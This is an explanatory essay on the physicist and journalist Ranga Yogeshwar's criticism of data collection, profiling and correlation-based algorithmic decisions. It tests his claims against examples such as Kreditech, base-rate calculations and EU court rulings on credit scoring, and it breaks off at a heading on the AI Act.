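# Ranga Yogeshwar on algorithms, data collection and the power of technology platforms

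## Who is Ranga Yogeshwar, and what does he argue about data and algorithms?

Ranga Yogeshwar (born in Luxembourg in 1959) is a physicist and science journalist, best known to German viewers for presenting the science programme *Quarks* on public television from 1993 to 2018. Since the mid-2010s he has also criticised how companies and authorities collect data about people and let computers draw conclusions from it. He makes this case in a book, lectures and interviews, which are aimed more at the general public, managers and doctors than at researchers.

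Ranga Yogeshwar's father was an engineer from India and his mother an artist from Luxembourg, and he spent most of his early childhood in India. His grandfather was S. R. Ranganathan, a mathematician and librarian who devised the colon classification, a scheme for cataloguing books by combining several aspects of their subject. Yogeshwar studied experimental particle physics and astrophysics at Aachen and worked at the Swiss Institute for Nuclear Research, CERN and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. He turned to journalism in 1983. Three years later, after the Chernobyl reactor accident, he explained technology on camera for the first time, as Dohnke reports in *We need to change* (2018), an interview for the magazine of the car-parts maker Schaeffler.

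In 1987 he became a science editor at Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR), the public broadcaster in Cologne, which later developed *Quarks* for him. He ran WDR's television science group from 2001 to 2005, according to the London Speaker Bureau, which offers him as a speaker. Since 2008 he has worked as an independent journalist and author, though he continued to present *Quarks* for another ten years. In another of his programmes, *Wissen vor 8*, he had exactly 145 seconds to explain a topic. He brings the habits of television to his writing about data, preferring objects and scenes to theory and rarely qualifying his claims.

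Yogeshwar argues that people hand over data that reveal more than they realise. In *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* (2017), "Next Exit: Future", he writes that all of us willingly feed a hungry data machinery with our most intimate secrets. Companies and authorities then, he says, run the data through statistical models and act on the results in lending, hiring or policing. Nobody can say exactly why a model produced a given result, so the people affected have no explanation they can challenge. He also argues that the owners of these systems gain power within a few years, and that democracies notice only afterwards that they need rules. He told Carbajosa (2018), in an interview for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, that lawmakers have begun to regulate privacy, but very slowly compared with the speed of innovation.

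The steps in Yogeshwar's argument depend on one another. Data would do people little harm if nobody acted on it, and a model would be less of a threat if its owner had to justify every result. Slow lawmaking would matter less if the technology also took decades to spread. A critic can therefore accept one step and still reject the conclusion, for example by agreeing that people give away too much data but arguing that courts and regulators can cope.

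Yogeshwar calls himself an optimist, and these criticisms do not make him an opponent of technology. His remedy is "reflected progress", in which a society first decides what it wants and then looks for technology that serves it. In April 2018 he told Dohnke that people treat new technology like children who unwrap a present and start playing at once, and that progress lacks a user manual. In October he used the same image more hopefully, telling Carbajosa that children reach for the instructions when the toy fails to work, and that he thought society was beginning to read them.

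### The terms he uses

Yogeshwar applies the word *algorithm* to many things. Strictly speaking, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. The first chapter of his book begins with the example of his family's automatic coffee machine, which grinds the beans, heats the water and measures the coffee out of sight. Every so often it stops until somebody empties the grounds. He complains that the machine has reduced him to pushing buttons.

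But when he warns about algorithms, he mostly means statistical models that sort or rate people from data. Developers supply a large number of past cases, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits them, so no programmer writes the rules line by line. The German radiology society (DRG) was referring to this when it titled its 2019 interview with him *Die Daten sind das Programm* ("The data are the program"). Anyone trying to find out why such a model treats two people differently has to examine the cases it learned from as well as the code, and even then may not find a reason that a person could state in a sentence.

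A *platform* is a digital service that connects many users and sets the rules for how they interact. Facebook, for instance, decides who may open an account, what a post may contain and which posts appear at the top of the page.

*Profiling* means combining data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour. An online shop does this when it uses what a customer bought, looked at and left in the basket to predict what the customer will want next. Yogeshwar says internet retailers already know their customers so well that they mix a few random advertisements in with the targeted ones so that people don't feel watched.

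In *scoring*, someone reduces such a profile to a number or category and bases a decision on it. In a simple version, a bank might award points for income, years in the same job and loans repaid on time, then refuse everyone whose total is below a cut-off. A refused applicant may not see the total that the clerk sees.

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will respond to. A familiar example is the row of suggested films on a streaming service. In an explainer, the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom lists streaming, news feeds and online shops as places where people encounter algorithms every day.

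These differences matter in judging his claims because a poor credit score, which can lose someone a home, does more harm than a poor film suggestion. Yogeshwar tends to group such uses together, as when he writes of algorithms spreading through every area of life "from bank loans to the choice of a partner". But he distinguished between uses when he told Carbajosa that errors do no harm in some applications but are unacceptable in those closely tied to democracy, and gave arrest as his example.

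### From the Schirrmacher debate to the lecture circuit

These ideas were discussed in Germany before Yogeshwar's book appeared. Frank Schirrmacher, one of the publishers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, used the paper's arts pages for a long argument about digital power. Kreye (2018), in *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, counts him among the first intellectuals to ask how science and technology are changing life and society. Augstein (2017), in *Reclaim Autonomy*, calls those pages the intellectual workbench for the critique of digital modernity.

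Augstein retells a case from 2010, when a volcano erupted in Iceland and air traffic across Europe stopped because a computer simulation in Britain indicated that dangerous ash was drifting through the atmosphere. On Augstein's account, nobody had measurements at that point. No authority wanted to answer for a crash, so none had any real discretion left, and officials ended up acting like algorithms themselves. The case illustrates Schirrmacher's worry that people can applaud or boo a computer's result but can no longer retrace how it was reached. The example is weaker than Augstein makes it sound, because a cautious human expert might also have advised grounding aircraft on an uncertain warning. But Yogeshwar later applied Schirrmacher's worry, that results bind people who cannot check them, to loans, job interviews and arrests.

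By the spring of 2014 Google had become the main subject of the debate. In a post of 2 May, *Wenn die FAZ über Google auf Englisch*, the blogger Marcel Weiß pointed his readers to the theorist Benjamin Bratton's reply to the paper's latest essay on the company, by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Bratton called the essay "just bad in multiple dimensions at once". The debate reached the government the same year, when Heiko Maas, then justice minister, published a draft charter of digital rights in the weekly *Die Zeit*. As Augstein quotes it, the charter states that no human being may become the object of an algorithm, that algorithms alone must not make decisions that disadvantage a person, and that the country needs an inspection body for algorithms, modelled on the TÜV, which tests German cars for roadworthiness.

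Schirrmacher died in 2014. He and Yogeshwar had been close friends, and Yogeshwar dedicated *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* to him. Yogeshwar would have liked to undertake the project with him, according to re:publica's *Progressing in a More Reflective Way with Ranga Yogeshwar*, the announcement of his 2018 talk at that Berlin conference on digital society. Schirrmacher had praised Yogeshwar as a "unique translator" of science into language. The description is fair, since much of what Yogeshwar says about data was already circulating among Schirrmacher's authors by 2014. Yogeshwar added a physicist's training, a television audience and examples he had gone to see for himself.

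The book came out in October 2017. Besides data, it covers the media, the role of women, the value of old cultural goods, and Yogeshwar's visits to a cloning laboratory in South Korea and a ruined nuclear plant in Japan. The chapters share a common theme, the speed of technological change. Yogeshwar writes that the telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users, the mobile phone 16, Facebook 4.4 and WhatsApp 2.2. Electric light spread slowly enough for each generation to adapt to it; half a century after Berlin installed its first electric street lamps, a quarter of the city's people still lived without electricity. He concludes that the erosion of privacy and the use of algorithms have arrived "without our being asked".

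Yogeshwar traces the idea behind this to the mechanical clock. Before clocks, people lived by vague times such as dusk and daybreak, and the clock put a number on each of them. In the middle of the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens made clocks far more accurate by coupling the mechanism to a pendulum, whose period stays constant. Yogeshwar once spent a week building a wooden pendulum clock to understand how it worked. People then organised factories, railways and offices around clock time, and at the end of the nineteenth century the engineer Frederick Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch. In his view, the digital revolution extends to everything else the assumption that the variety of a life can be turned into streams of numbers and then calculated.

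This is persuasive as history but incomplete as an argument about profiling. A clock counts a regular motion that anyone can check against another clock, whereas a profile is a guess at something nobody has measured, such as a mood or an intention. Profiling can be right about most people and still be wrong about a particular person.

In 2018, besides giving the re:publica talk and the interviews with Dohnke and Carbajosa, he presented his argument in a keynote at solutions.hamburg, a business conference on digitisation. *Man and machine*, a summary of the speech by the IT company mgm technology partners, reports that he spoke for more than 45 minutes about how digital technology changes the media, medicine and democracy. One of his examples, which covers nearly every term defined above, was an imaginary electronic book whose camera follows the reader's eyes and pupils. The book rewrites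 its remaining chapters to suit the reader's reactions. Later it turns out that the book belongs to a drug company, has detected early signs of Parkinson's disease and has already booked an appointment with a neurologist.

The following year he gave the keynote on artificial intelligence at the opening of the 100th German radiology congress. In the accompanying interview with the German radiology society (DRG), he asked who is responsible when a system detects a malignant tumour and an experienced doctor comes to the opposite conclusion. Yogeshwar has stayed in public life since then, and Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, lists him as an attendee for 2026. But he made his main statements on data and platforms in the years up to 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use, and he was thinking of credit scores, search engines and social networks.

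### A journalist's argument, often on company stages

Yogeshwar makes these arguments in public as a journalist, and he did not collect the figures he cites. He mixes reports of events that a reader can look up, forecasts, and judgements, which measurement cannot settle, about what a democracy owes its citizens. He sometimes attaches a date to a forecast. In 2018, for example, he told Carbajosa that within five years one would meet joggers who do not enjoy running and do it only so that it shows up in their data. He also repeats himself, so an example that appears in three interviews counts as only one piece of evidence.

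Companies hosted a good part of Yogeshwar's commentary on data and algorithms. Several of his clearest statements come from video interviews on the website of Deutsche Telekom, which launched a campaign on "digital responsibility" at the end of 2015. The interviews are undated, but the accompanying biography, Deutsche Telekom's *Ranga Yogeshwar*, still describes him as the presenter of *Quarks*, which suggests that they predate the 2018 handover. The company is open about its interest, explaining that because it provides the networks for the digital revolution, it wants to raise awareness of the risks "but especially for the great opportunities". It says it sees itself as a moderator who lets others speak. Deutsche Telekom's *Digital responsibility specials* lists his contributions alongside conversations that the company's chief executive held with the heads of Google and Singularity University,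 a Californian training company.

Even in Deutsche Telekom's video interview *Why do we freely provide so much data?*, Yogeshwar describes free online services as business deals that lack transparency and warns that users could end up like marionettes on strings. But he names only Facebook and Google. The interviewer had asked why people post so much about themselves yet fear data retention, which in Germany usually means the storage of connection records by telephone and internet providers such as Deutsche Telekom. His answer does not address that storage. The video is short and edited, so it does not show whether he avoided the subject or found the platforms more important. These interviews are unlikely to cover what network operators know about their customers.

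Yogeshwar's core argument does not change with the publication, though the remedies he mentions do. In his book, written for a trade publisher with no network to sell, he makes the same case against careless data-sharing in stronger words. He raised the possibility of breaking up Google and Amazon in his interview with *El País*, whereas in the car-parts maker's magazine he asked the large platforms to disclose their algorithms.

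Some of his words also reach the reader second-hand, which can alter them. According to mgm technology partners' summary of the Hamburg speech, voice analysis can already predict with 98 per cent probability whether someone will develop Parkinson's disease. In the interview with the DRG, he makes a more modest claim, apparently about the same research, that a system can detect the disease from speech with an astonishing hit rate. Detecting an existing illness is much easier than predicting a future one, and it is unclear from the summary whether the claim about prediction came from Yogeshwar or the company's writer.

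## Why do people give away their data, and what does it reveal?

In his interview with Deutsche Telekom, Yogeshwar gave several reasons why people who fear state-ordered data retention still post private details voluntarily. He began with the most innocent, the wish to share, which he called "something very wonderful". The internet lets people share with an enormous audience, and some now post everything about their day, starting with breakfast.

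His second reason is that the transaction is hidden. Users exchange their data for a search or a Facebook account, but nobody has ever put a price on that data. They get the benefit, such as a route home or a message from a friend, immediately and have no price to weigh it against, so the deal looks like pure gain. After a while they depend on the benefit and may find it "impossible to pull the plug".

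Yogeshwar also describes a loop in which companies process people's data and use the results to influence what they buy next, which leads him to ask "who is actually programming whom?" The loop is more a consequence of sharing data than a reason for it. But it can strengthen the other reasons, since an offer that fits well encourages the user to stay, and every response supplies more data.

In *Big Data is Watching You* (2018), Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher then at the Free University of Berlin, offers an explanation for why people who give away their data fear the state more than Facebook. He argues that liberal societies distrust data collection by the state, sometimes rightly, but do not extend that distrust to companies. Secret services are easy to criticise because they act covertly and are backed by the police. With a platform, people tell themselves that they decide what to hand over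 and that the decision affects nobody else. Mühlhoff suspects that anger at the secret services is sometimes a way for people to avoid thinking about their own habits. He bases this on his reading of the public debate, and testing it would require surveys.

### Is the sharing voluntary?

Mühlhoff doubts that users give their data freely. He writes that hardly anyone reads the terms of service, partly because they are long and partly because refusing them means giving up the service. Most users regard Google or Facebook as infrastructure, like the water supply, and feel that they cannot do without it. He distinguishes three ways in which their consent falls short.

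In the first, a company collects data without users noticing, though not secretly. Mühlhoff's example is a Google search in the Firefox browser, whose code he examined. Suppose the top result is the German news site Tagesschau. When the pointer rests on the link, the browser displays Tagesschau's address. As soon as the user presses the mouse button, a small program in the page swaps that address for a longer one at Google. When the user releases the button, the browser visits Google first, and Google's server forwards it to Tagesschau within milliseconds. On the way, the browser transmits eleven values, including which result the user chose and its position in the list. Google can learn from many such clicks which results people prefer. At the time, anyone could check this by pressing the button on a link, dragging the pointer away before releasing it, and looking at the address again.

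In the second way, users hand over data knowingly but without full information, as when they log in to another company's website with their Google or Facebook account. In the third, users know exactly what they are disclosing, but they also do the unpaid work of making it machine-readable, for example by filling in a Facebook profile. This third case is the weakest, because anyone can leave a profile empty. The Google case is much stronger, since users can hardly agree to a detour they have not noticed.

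In the interview, Yogeshwar describes people as "addicted" to the benefits, which places the problem with the user. He comes closer to Mühlhoff in his book. In *Next Exit*, the publisher's English sample of the book, Yogeshwar (2017) imagines an app that asks for access to a phone's sensors "to improve certain services". He suggests that a more honest button would read "May we track your way of life?"

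Yogeshwar also expects voluntary sharing to turn into compulsion. His example is the insurer Generali, which announced that it would use apps to record its customers' fitness, diet and lifestyle and attract them with discounts. He does not explain how a discount becomes compulsory, but one plausible route is that the healthiest customers share first, because they gain most. The insurer can then assume that the remaining customers are less healthy on average, and it raises their prices. That gives the healthiest of those a reason to share too, and the process repeats until anyone who withholds data looks like a bad risk. Yogeshwar told Carbajosa that this would end the freedom to drink a glass of wine in the evening or smoke a cigar, beginning with health insurance and soon spreading to other areas. A law that stopped insurers from pricing on such data would prevent this process, so the outcome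 is less certain than he makes it sound.

One fair objection to Mühlhoff is that people can feel a service is indispensable without being forced to use it. Other search engines exist, and nobody has to post a picture of their breakfast. But how voluntary the sharing is depends on the kind of data. People mostly choose what they post, but they leave clicks, movements and typing rhythms behind without choosing to, and Yogeshwar's most worrying examples rely on such traces.

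### From harmless data to sensitive conclusions

Yogeshwar explains the process with an ordinary smartphone. Its acceleration sensor, a chip three millimetres square, contains a silicon bar a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that works as a spring. When the phone moves, the bar lags behind, and the chip electrically registers the change in its distance from an electrode. A barometer next to the chip can detect a change in height of about one metre. Together, these seemingly impersonal readings can reveal what the phone's owner is doing. If the phone bobs up and down in a certain rhythm while the air pressure falls, the owner is climbing stairs, and an owner who gets steadily slower may be tired or unfit.

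It takes a few more clues to tell that someone is dancing. The movements are vigorous and rhythmic, but air pressure and location stay the same. Dancing is more likely at 11 p.m. than at 11 a.m., the location may match a nightclub, and the microphone can pick up the song. Each clue fits many activities, so the conclusion comes from combining the clues.

A person could work all this out by hand. But nobody knows beforehand which signals indicate an illness or a mood, so analysts train a model on people whose condition they already know and then apply it to somebody new. They can fill gaps in a profile in a similar way. According to the announcement of a 2019 talk at re:publica, data scientists estimate what users have withheld by comparing them with millions of others, and the result is "statistical truth - not your personal truth". The people in Mühlhoff's account who believe their disclosures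 affect only themselves are mistaken, because someone who makes an illness public may help a company detect it in people who kept theirs private.

In his story of the electronic book that watches its reader, Yogeshwar also describes smaller clues about the reader. Someone who stumbles over "polyvinylpolypyrrolidone", a substance brewers use, is probably not a chemist. Someone who reads "prosopagnosia", the inability to recognise faces, without slowing down may have medical training. More typing errors than usual could indicate tiredness or illness. Each guess is weak on its own, since a reader may also pause because the doorbell rang, and the value of the guesses depends on how many agree.

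His best-documented medical example is Parkinson's disease, which affects the muscles of the voice. The British mathematician Max Little had written software that used voice recordings to assess how well patients were recovering from vocal cord surgery. A colleague then gave him recordings of healthy people and of Parkinson's patients, and the software could tell them apart. Yogeshwar puts its accuracy at 99 per cent, even for early stages of the disease.

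Even with a figure that high, the reliability of a positive result depends on who takes the test. Yogeshwar writes that more than six million people worldwide have Parkinson's, which is roughly 800 in every million. Suppose a company screened a million people at random with software that correctly classified about 99 per cent of the sick and 99 per cent of the healthy. It would flag 792 patients and 9,992 healthy people. Only about 7 in every 100 alarms would be right, so most messages like the one the fictional reader receives about an appointment would go to people without the disease. The proportion would be better among older people, who get Parkinson's more often, and a neurologist can examine anyone the software flags.

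In the DRG interview, Yogeshwar also said that researchers had published a method at the end of 2018 for identifying certain genetic disorders from pictures of faces. He named no study, but he was probably referring to DeepGestalt, a face-analysis system that its developers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2019. The idea is plausible because some genetic disorders alter the shape of the face, and specialists already look for such signs. It also supports his wider point, since people post portraits more readily than almost anything else. However, he did not distinguish between helping a doctor decide which disorder a patient has and picking out affected people from a mass of holiday photographs, where nearly everyone is healthy. He also said that a system might one day conclude from many correlated data that a woman has breast cancer before she has had a mammogram, but he cited no research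 for this.

People sometimes supply medical data by playing a game. In *Sea Hero Quest*, a free game from 2016, players study a sea chart for a few seconds and then steer a boat from memory. Researchers hoped to learn how well people of different ages find their way, because a poor sense of direction can be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease. Yogeshwar approves of the purpose but points out in his book that the anonymised data belonged to Deutsche Telekom and that universities had to ask the company for access. His complaint about hidden transactions therefore extends to the company that hosted his video interviews.

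### His experiments on himself

Yogeshwar has documented few experiments with his own data. The main one takes up about seven pages of his book, under the title "My digital betrayal – a self-experiment in surveillance". Hauck reports in a review for a German physics portal that Yogeshwar spent a day or so finding out how it feels when outsiders can access everything on one's phone, including its location, conversations and pictures. He found this violation of his privacy disturbing. He then raises a broader fear that people who start by following a navigation app's detours will end up leaving their judgement to the device, and asks how long it will be before we trust digital portraits more than real people. Hauck does not mention anything that an observer worked out about Yogeshwar.

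The other experiment, which was closer to a demonstration, took place at Tobii Tech near Stockholm, a developer of eye tracking that Yogeshwar visited during a four-day tour of Swedish technology companies. He sat at a monitor with two small cameras and infrared sensors, looked at crosshairs so that an engineer could calibrate the system, and then viewed a few pictures, including a landscape, a street and a party. The engineer could tell immediately that he had glanced at a woman's breasts. The recording also showed that, without being aware of it, he looked first at the eyes of every face, then at the mouth, and kept returning to the eyes. Another camera measured his pupils, which widen involuntarily with mental effort as well as in dim light.

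Other people have recorded themselves for longer. In November 2013 a young Dutchman, Ton Siedsma, let researchers collect the metadata from his phone for a week, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How your innocent Smartphone passes on almost your entire Life*. The metadata included whom he contacted, where the phone was and which websites he visited, but not the content of his calls and messages. Reason (2014), an American magazine, reported a total of 15,000 records, about one every forty seconds. From these, researchers at a university and a security firm worked out where he was whenever he used the phone, and a good deal about his private and working life. In *Privacy is dead*, Loebel describes tracking his own position by satellite for five years as an experiment.

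Experiments like these can prove that something is possible. Reconstructing one ordinary man's week from metadata is enough to show that metadata is not harmless. The subject can also say which conclusions are correct, which the analysts often cannot. But to measure how often such inferences are right, researchers would have to test them on many people whose circumstances they could check. Volunteers also know that they are being watched, and may behave differently.

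Yogeshwar's unease is even harder to generalise. Mühlhoff describes people who shrug, say they have nothing to hide, or think the companies already know so much that a little more makes no difference. A day of surveillance might shake some of them as it shook Yogeshwar, but we can't tell from his reaction how many.

### Sorting people by threat

In Deutsche Telekom's *Ranga Yogeshwar on the Internet as the midwife of a democratic world*, Yogeshwar defends the internet because it lets citizens answer back and organise. But he says that "large-scale hysteria about terror" encourages authorities to use profiles to sort people by whether they really belong and whether they could be a threat. He adds that democracy is not the norm in many countries, and that dictatorships could easily obtain the same tool.

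West German police had used a simple version of it in the 1970s. To find members of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, they combined residents' registration data with details of their cars, where their flats were and how they paid for electricity. Yogeshwar writes that these few characteristics were enough to locate terrorists, and asks readers to imagine a model with thousands. More characteristics can narrow a search, but the problem described for Parkinson's disease remains. Terrorists are far rarer than Parkinson's patients, so even a very accurate model would mostly flag innocent people. Unlike a healthy person flagged for Parkinson's, who can see a neurologist and be reassured, a person on a list of suspects may never find out.

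He had given a similar warning in the summer of 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained users' data from American internet companies. In *Digital disobedience*, Görtz (2013) interviewed him and Schirrmacher for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Yogeshwar said that surveillance now gathered many times what the Stasi, the East German secret police, had known, and that Germany's history obliged it to say no. The comparison is believable as a matter of quantity, but the Stasi did its damage by acting on what it knew, with informers and prisons, and a larger store of data does not by itself make a state as oppressive.

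He takes account of this in his remark about dictatorships, which concerns what a government without independent courts could do with data that a democracy handles with some restraint. He wants societies to recognise such developments and ensure that they "cannot spread". That would be hard to achieve, since a dictatorship can build its own systems whatever Germany decides. European rules have a better chance of limiting what companies store. Mühlhoff writes that the large platforms' collections far exceed those of state agencies, and PRISM showed that a government can draw on them. People who oppose data retention but tell Facebook everything may therefore be giving the state their data anyway.

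## What does he think is wrong with decisions based on correlations?

When a bank or a police force acts on a profile, the person affected usually wants to know why, but Yogeshwar doubts that anyone can say. When the interviewer in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-interview with Ranga Yogeshwar* asked him whether algorithms have prejudices, he didn't answer directly and instead talked about what counts as a reason.

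He says the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that set reason above inherited authority, was based on *causality*, the relation in which one thing brings about another. Courts still rely on it, since they have to establish who did what, and why, before they convict anyone. But the models now taking over human decisions use *correlation*, a statistical tendency of two things to occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Someone whom such a model rejects therefore gets no reason. Institutions also act before anything has happened. The police used to get involved only after somebody had committed a crime, but now a raised probability is enough, and in medicine a predicted illness can already lead to treatment. Individuals cannot tell whether such a result is right, so they come to depend on it. He concludes that modern technology is leading back to the Middle Ages and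 making algorithms "a matter of fate".

An invented example shows the difference he sees between correlation and cause. Suppose a lender notices that people who have moved house three times in two years repay their loans less often. Moving need not be the cause. Some may have lost their jobs, which made them look for cheaper flats and fall behind on payments. The lender can ignore the reason, because the pattern predicts missed payments either way. But an applicant who moved three times for better jobs is then rated as the same risk as people who lost theirs.

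Yogeshwar describes the usual technique correctly. In the University of Hamburg's *How Can AI Recognize Causality?* (2025), the researcher Philipp Bach explains that machine learning has traditionally focused on predicting things such as purchases or diseases. Bach is studying whether it can also identify causes.

### The lender that could not say why

Yogeshwar gives the example of Kreditech, which he calls a bank. He says it judged applicants by data from social networks and e-mails. A software developer told him that when the system refused someone a loan, "we don't know the reason, either."

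Kreditech was an online lender founded in Germany in 2012. According to Harvard's *Kreditech*, it used any data it could get instead of conventional credit scores. The technology competition CODE_n, which interviewed the founder, Sebastian Diemer, put the number of data points at 10,000. That makes the developer's remark believable. Each entry may shift the result only slightly, and by an amount that depends on the others, so there may be no single entry that explains it. But the remark comes from one unnamed developer, and Yogeshwar does not say whether anyone at the firm had tried to find the reason. The firm could have looked for one by changing an applicant's entries one at a time and running the model again.

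He also doesn't mention whom the firm served. Diemer told CODE_n that Kreditech lent to people in emerging markets who had no credit history. A conventional bank could have explained clearly that it was turning these people down because it had no record of them, but they still would not have had a loan.

The firm was worth more than €230 million in 2017, but its value had plunged by December 2018 after large defaults in Russia and India, according to Finextra's *German fintech Monedo files for bankruptcy*. It changed its name to Monedo in March 2020 and filed for insolvency that September. During the pandemic, Spain and Poland had passed laws that let borrowers postpone repayment, which cut off the firm's largest sources of revenue, according to FinTech Futures' *German fintech lender Monedo files for bankruptcy*. No credit model could have foreseen those laws. The earlier defaults cast more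 doubt on the forecasts the company had promoted, but we would need to know how other lenders fared in the same countries before blaming the model.

The FR's *German fintech Monedo files for bankruptcy amid pandemic pressure* (2020) adds that the company focused on foreign markets because German law did not allow it to assess borrowers using publicly available data. If so, Yogeshwar was warning a German audience about a practice that German law already prevented.

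### Acting on a prediction

Crime is the clearest example of what can go wrong when institutions act early. In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 people will commit a serious offence in the coming year. A test correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
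| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the people flagged are future offenders, because future offenders are rare. Most of the Parkinson's alarms in the earlier calculation were false because the disease is also rare. For even half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1,100, instead of one in 20. The test still has some value, since a flagged person is almost 18 times as likely to offend as the average person. Whether anyone should use it depends on what happens to the people it flags. Offering all 5,085 of them help in finding work would do little harm, but arresting them would lock up 4,995 innocent people.

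Forecasts of more common events are more accurate, but often not accurate enough. In *Algorithmen und Teilhabe*, the computer scientist Zweig (2016) discusses a formula used in Oregon to rank offenders by their risk of reoffending. Given one offender who will reoffend and one who will not, the formula ranks the first as the higher risk 72 times out of 100. About a fifth of offenders reoffend. Zweig shows that with a ranking of roughly this quality, a judge who treated the top fifth as future reoffenders would be wrong about half of them.

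Zweig also explains that calling someone "70 per cent a criminal" means that 70 out of 100 people who resemble him in the recorded respects reoffend, not that he would reoffend in 70 per cent of his lives if he had several. Zweig calls judging him by this group *algorithmische Sippenhaftung*, after the practice of punishing a whole family for what one member did, though the man has never met these "relatives" and does not know who they are.

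He also can't prove the forecast wrong, because in prison he has no chance to show how he would have behaved outside. Zweig makes the same point about people who are refused loans, jobs or university places. A lender can see which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its records don't show which refusals were mistaken. This supports Yogeshwar's comparison with fate better than his own appeal to the Enlightenment does, because it shows how acting on a prediction prevents people from checking whether it was right.

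Having a judge look at the result may not help much. Zweig points out that a judge who ignores a warning and turns out to be wrong faces more blame than one who follows it. The judge is in much the same position as the officials who closed the airspace in 2010.

Zweig's talk also offers an answer to the question about prejudice that Yogeshwar passed over. The American news organisation ProPublica had examined a different program for predicting reoffending and found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. The program's maker disputed this. The program did not use race as an input, but other facts about a person can stand in for race if they are more common in one group than another. Zweig nevertheless thinks such systems could be more objective than people, provided that developers build them well, have sufficiently undistorted data and monitor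 them constantly.

Medicine fits his argument less well. Doctors have long prescribed tablets to people who have high blood pressure but feel healthy, because they are at higher risk of a stroke. Doctors cannot predict which of these patients would have a stroke without treatment, but trials comparing treated with untreated patients have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Patients can also decline the tablets. Yogeshwar mentions predicted illness and predicted crime together, without saying what is wrong with treating an illness early.

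### Is correlation to blame?

People relied on correlations long before computers did. A judge deciding on bail has to guess whether the defendant will flee, and looks at factors such as a steady job and family nearby. A doctor is quicker to suspect a heart attack when a sixty-year-old smoker has chest pain than when a teenager does. Life insurers in the eighteenth century charged by age without knowing what any particular customer would die of. Enlightenment thinkers were also less united on causation than Yogeshwar suggests. David Hume, one of the leading philosophers of the period, argued that we never observe causes, only one kind of event regularly following another.

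Yogeshwar could reply that judges differ, so a defendant who meets a harsh one may meet a lenient one on appeal, whereas an applicant refused by one lender will be refused by every lender that uses the same score. That is a serious objection to institutions widely sharing a model, but it would apply equally to a model based on true causes.

He also treats two complaints as one, that models replace causes with correlations and that nobody can explain their results. A bank's simple points table consists entirely of correlations, yet a clerk can explain every point in it. A model can also be accurate even if nobody can follow how it works. For example, a neurologist can check the Parkinson's software's result even if the software gives no reason that a patient could understand.

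German law already accepts correlation as a basis for lending. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, sets out the German rule that a company may score people only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the behaviour it wants to predict, and may not rely on addresses alone. The company need not show what causes that behaviour. There is good reason to treat loans differently from criminal trials, because a court that punishes someone accuses them of something and so has to show what they did, while a bank that refuses a loan accuses nobody. Yogeshwar's appeal to causality is therefore strongest where the state detains people because of a forecast, and weaker where a company decides whom to do business with.

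### Can a refused applicant now ask why?

In the interview, Yogeshwar said that someone refused a loan has "no way of asking what the reason was". The woman in the 2023 case, whom the judgment calls OQ, had tried to find out. A lender had turned her down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It called these trade secrets and said the lender had made the decision. The lender would generally not have known how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, so it probably could not have explained the refusal either.

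OQ's problem was different from the one Kreditech's developer described. SCHUFA could have told her how it weighted the factors but chose not to, and a law can change that more easily than it can make a complicated model understandable.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse an applicant whose score is too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender relies so strongly on a score, calculating the score is already a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA could therefore no longer avoid the rules by arguing that the bank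 made the decision. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court, which had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

An Austrian case settled what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

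The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. It cannot simply hand over a formula or list every step of the calculation, or excuse itself by saying the calculation is too complex. The CJEU suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

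A company can give such an explanation even if nobody fully understands its model, by changing an entry and running the model again. The applicant might learn that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. She would know why the company refused her, but not why people who stay at one address repay more reliably, or whether that has anything to do with her. Some explanations would also be of little use. An expert in CK's case listed date of birth and sex among the data that the agency might have to disclose. A woman who learns that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older can do nothing about it, and Yogeshwar's talk of fate seems fair.

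His remark that applicants cannot ask was close to the truth for OQ in 2018, but it no longer describes EU law. Getting an answer can still take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the enforcing authority decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years later and only interpreted the law. The national court still has to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Applicants may also lack Article 22's protection if a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence and is genuinely free to overrule it.

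### The AI Act

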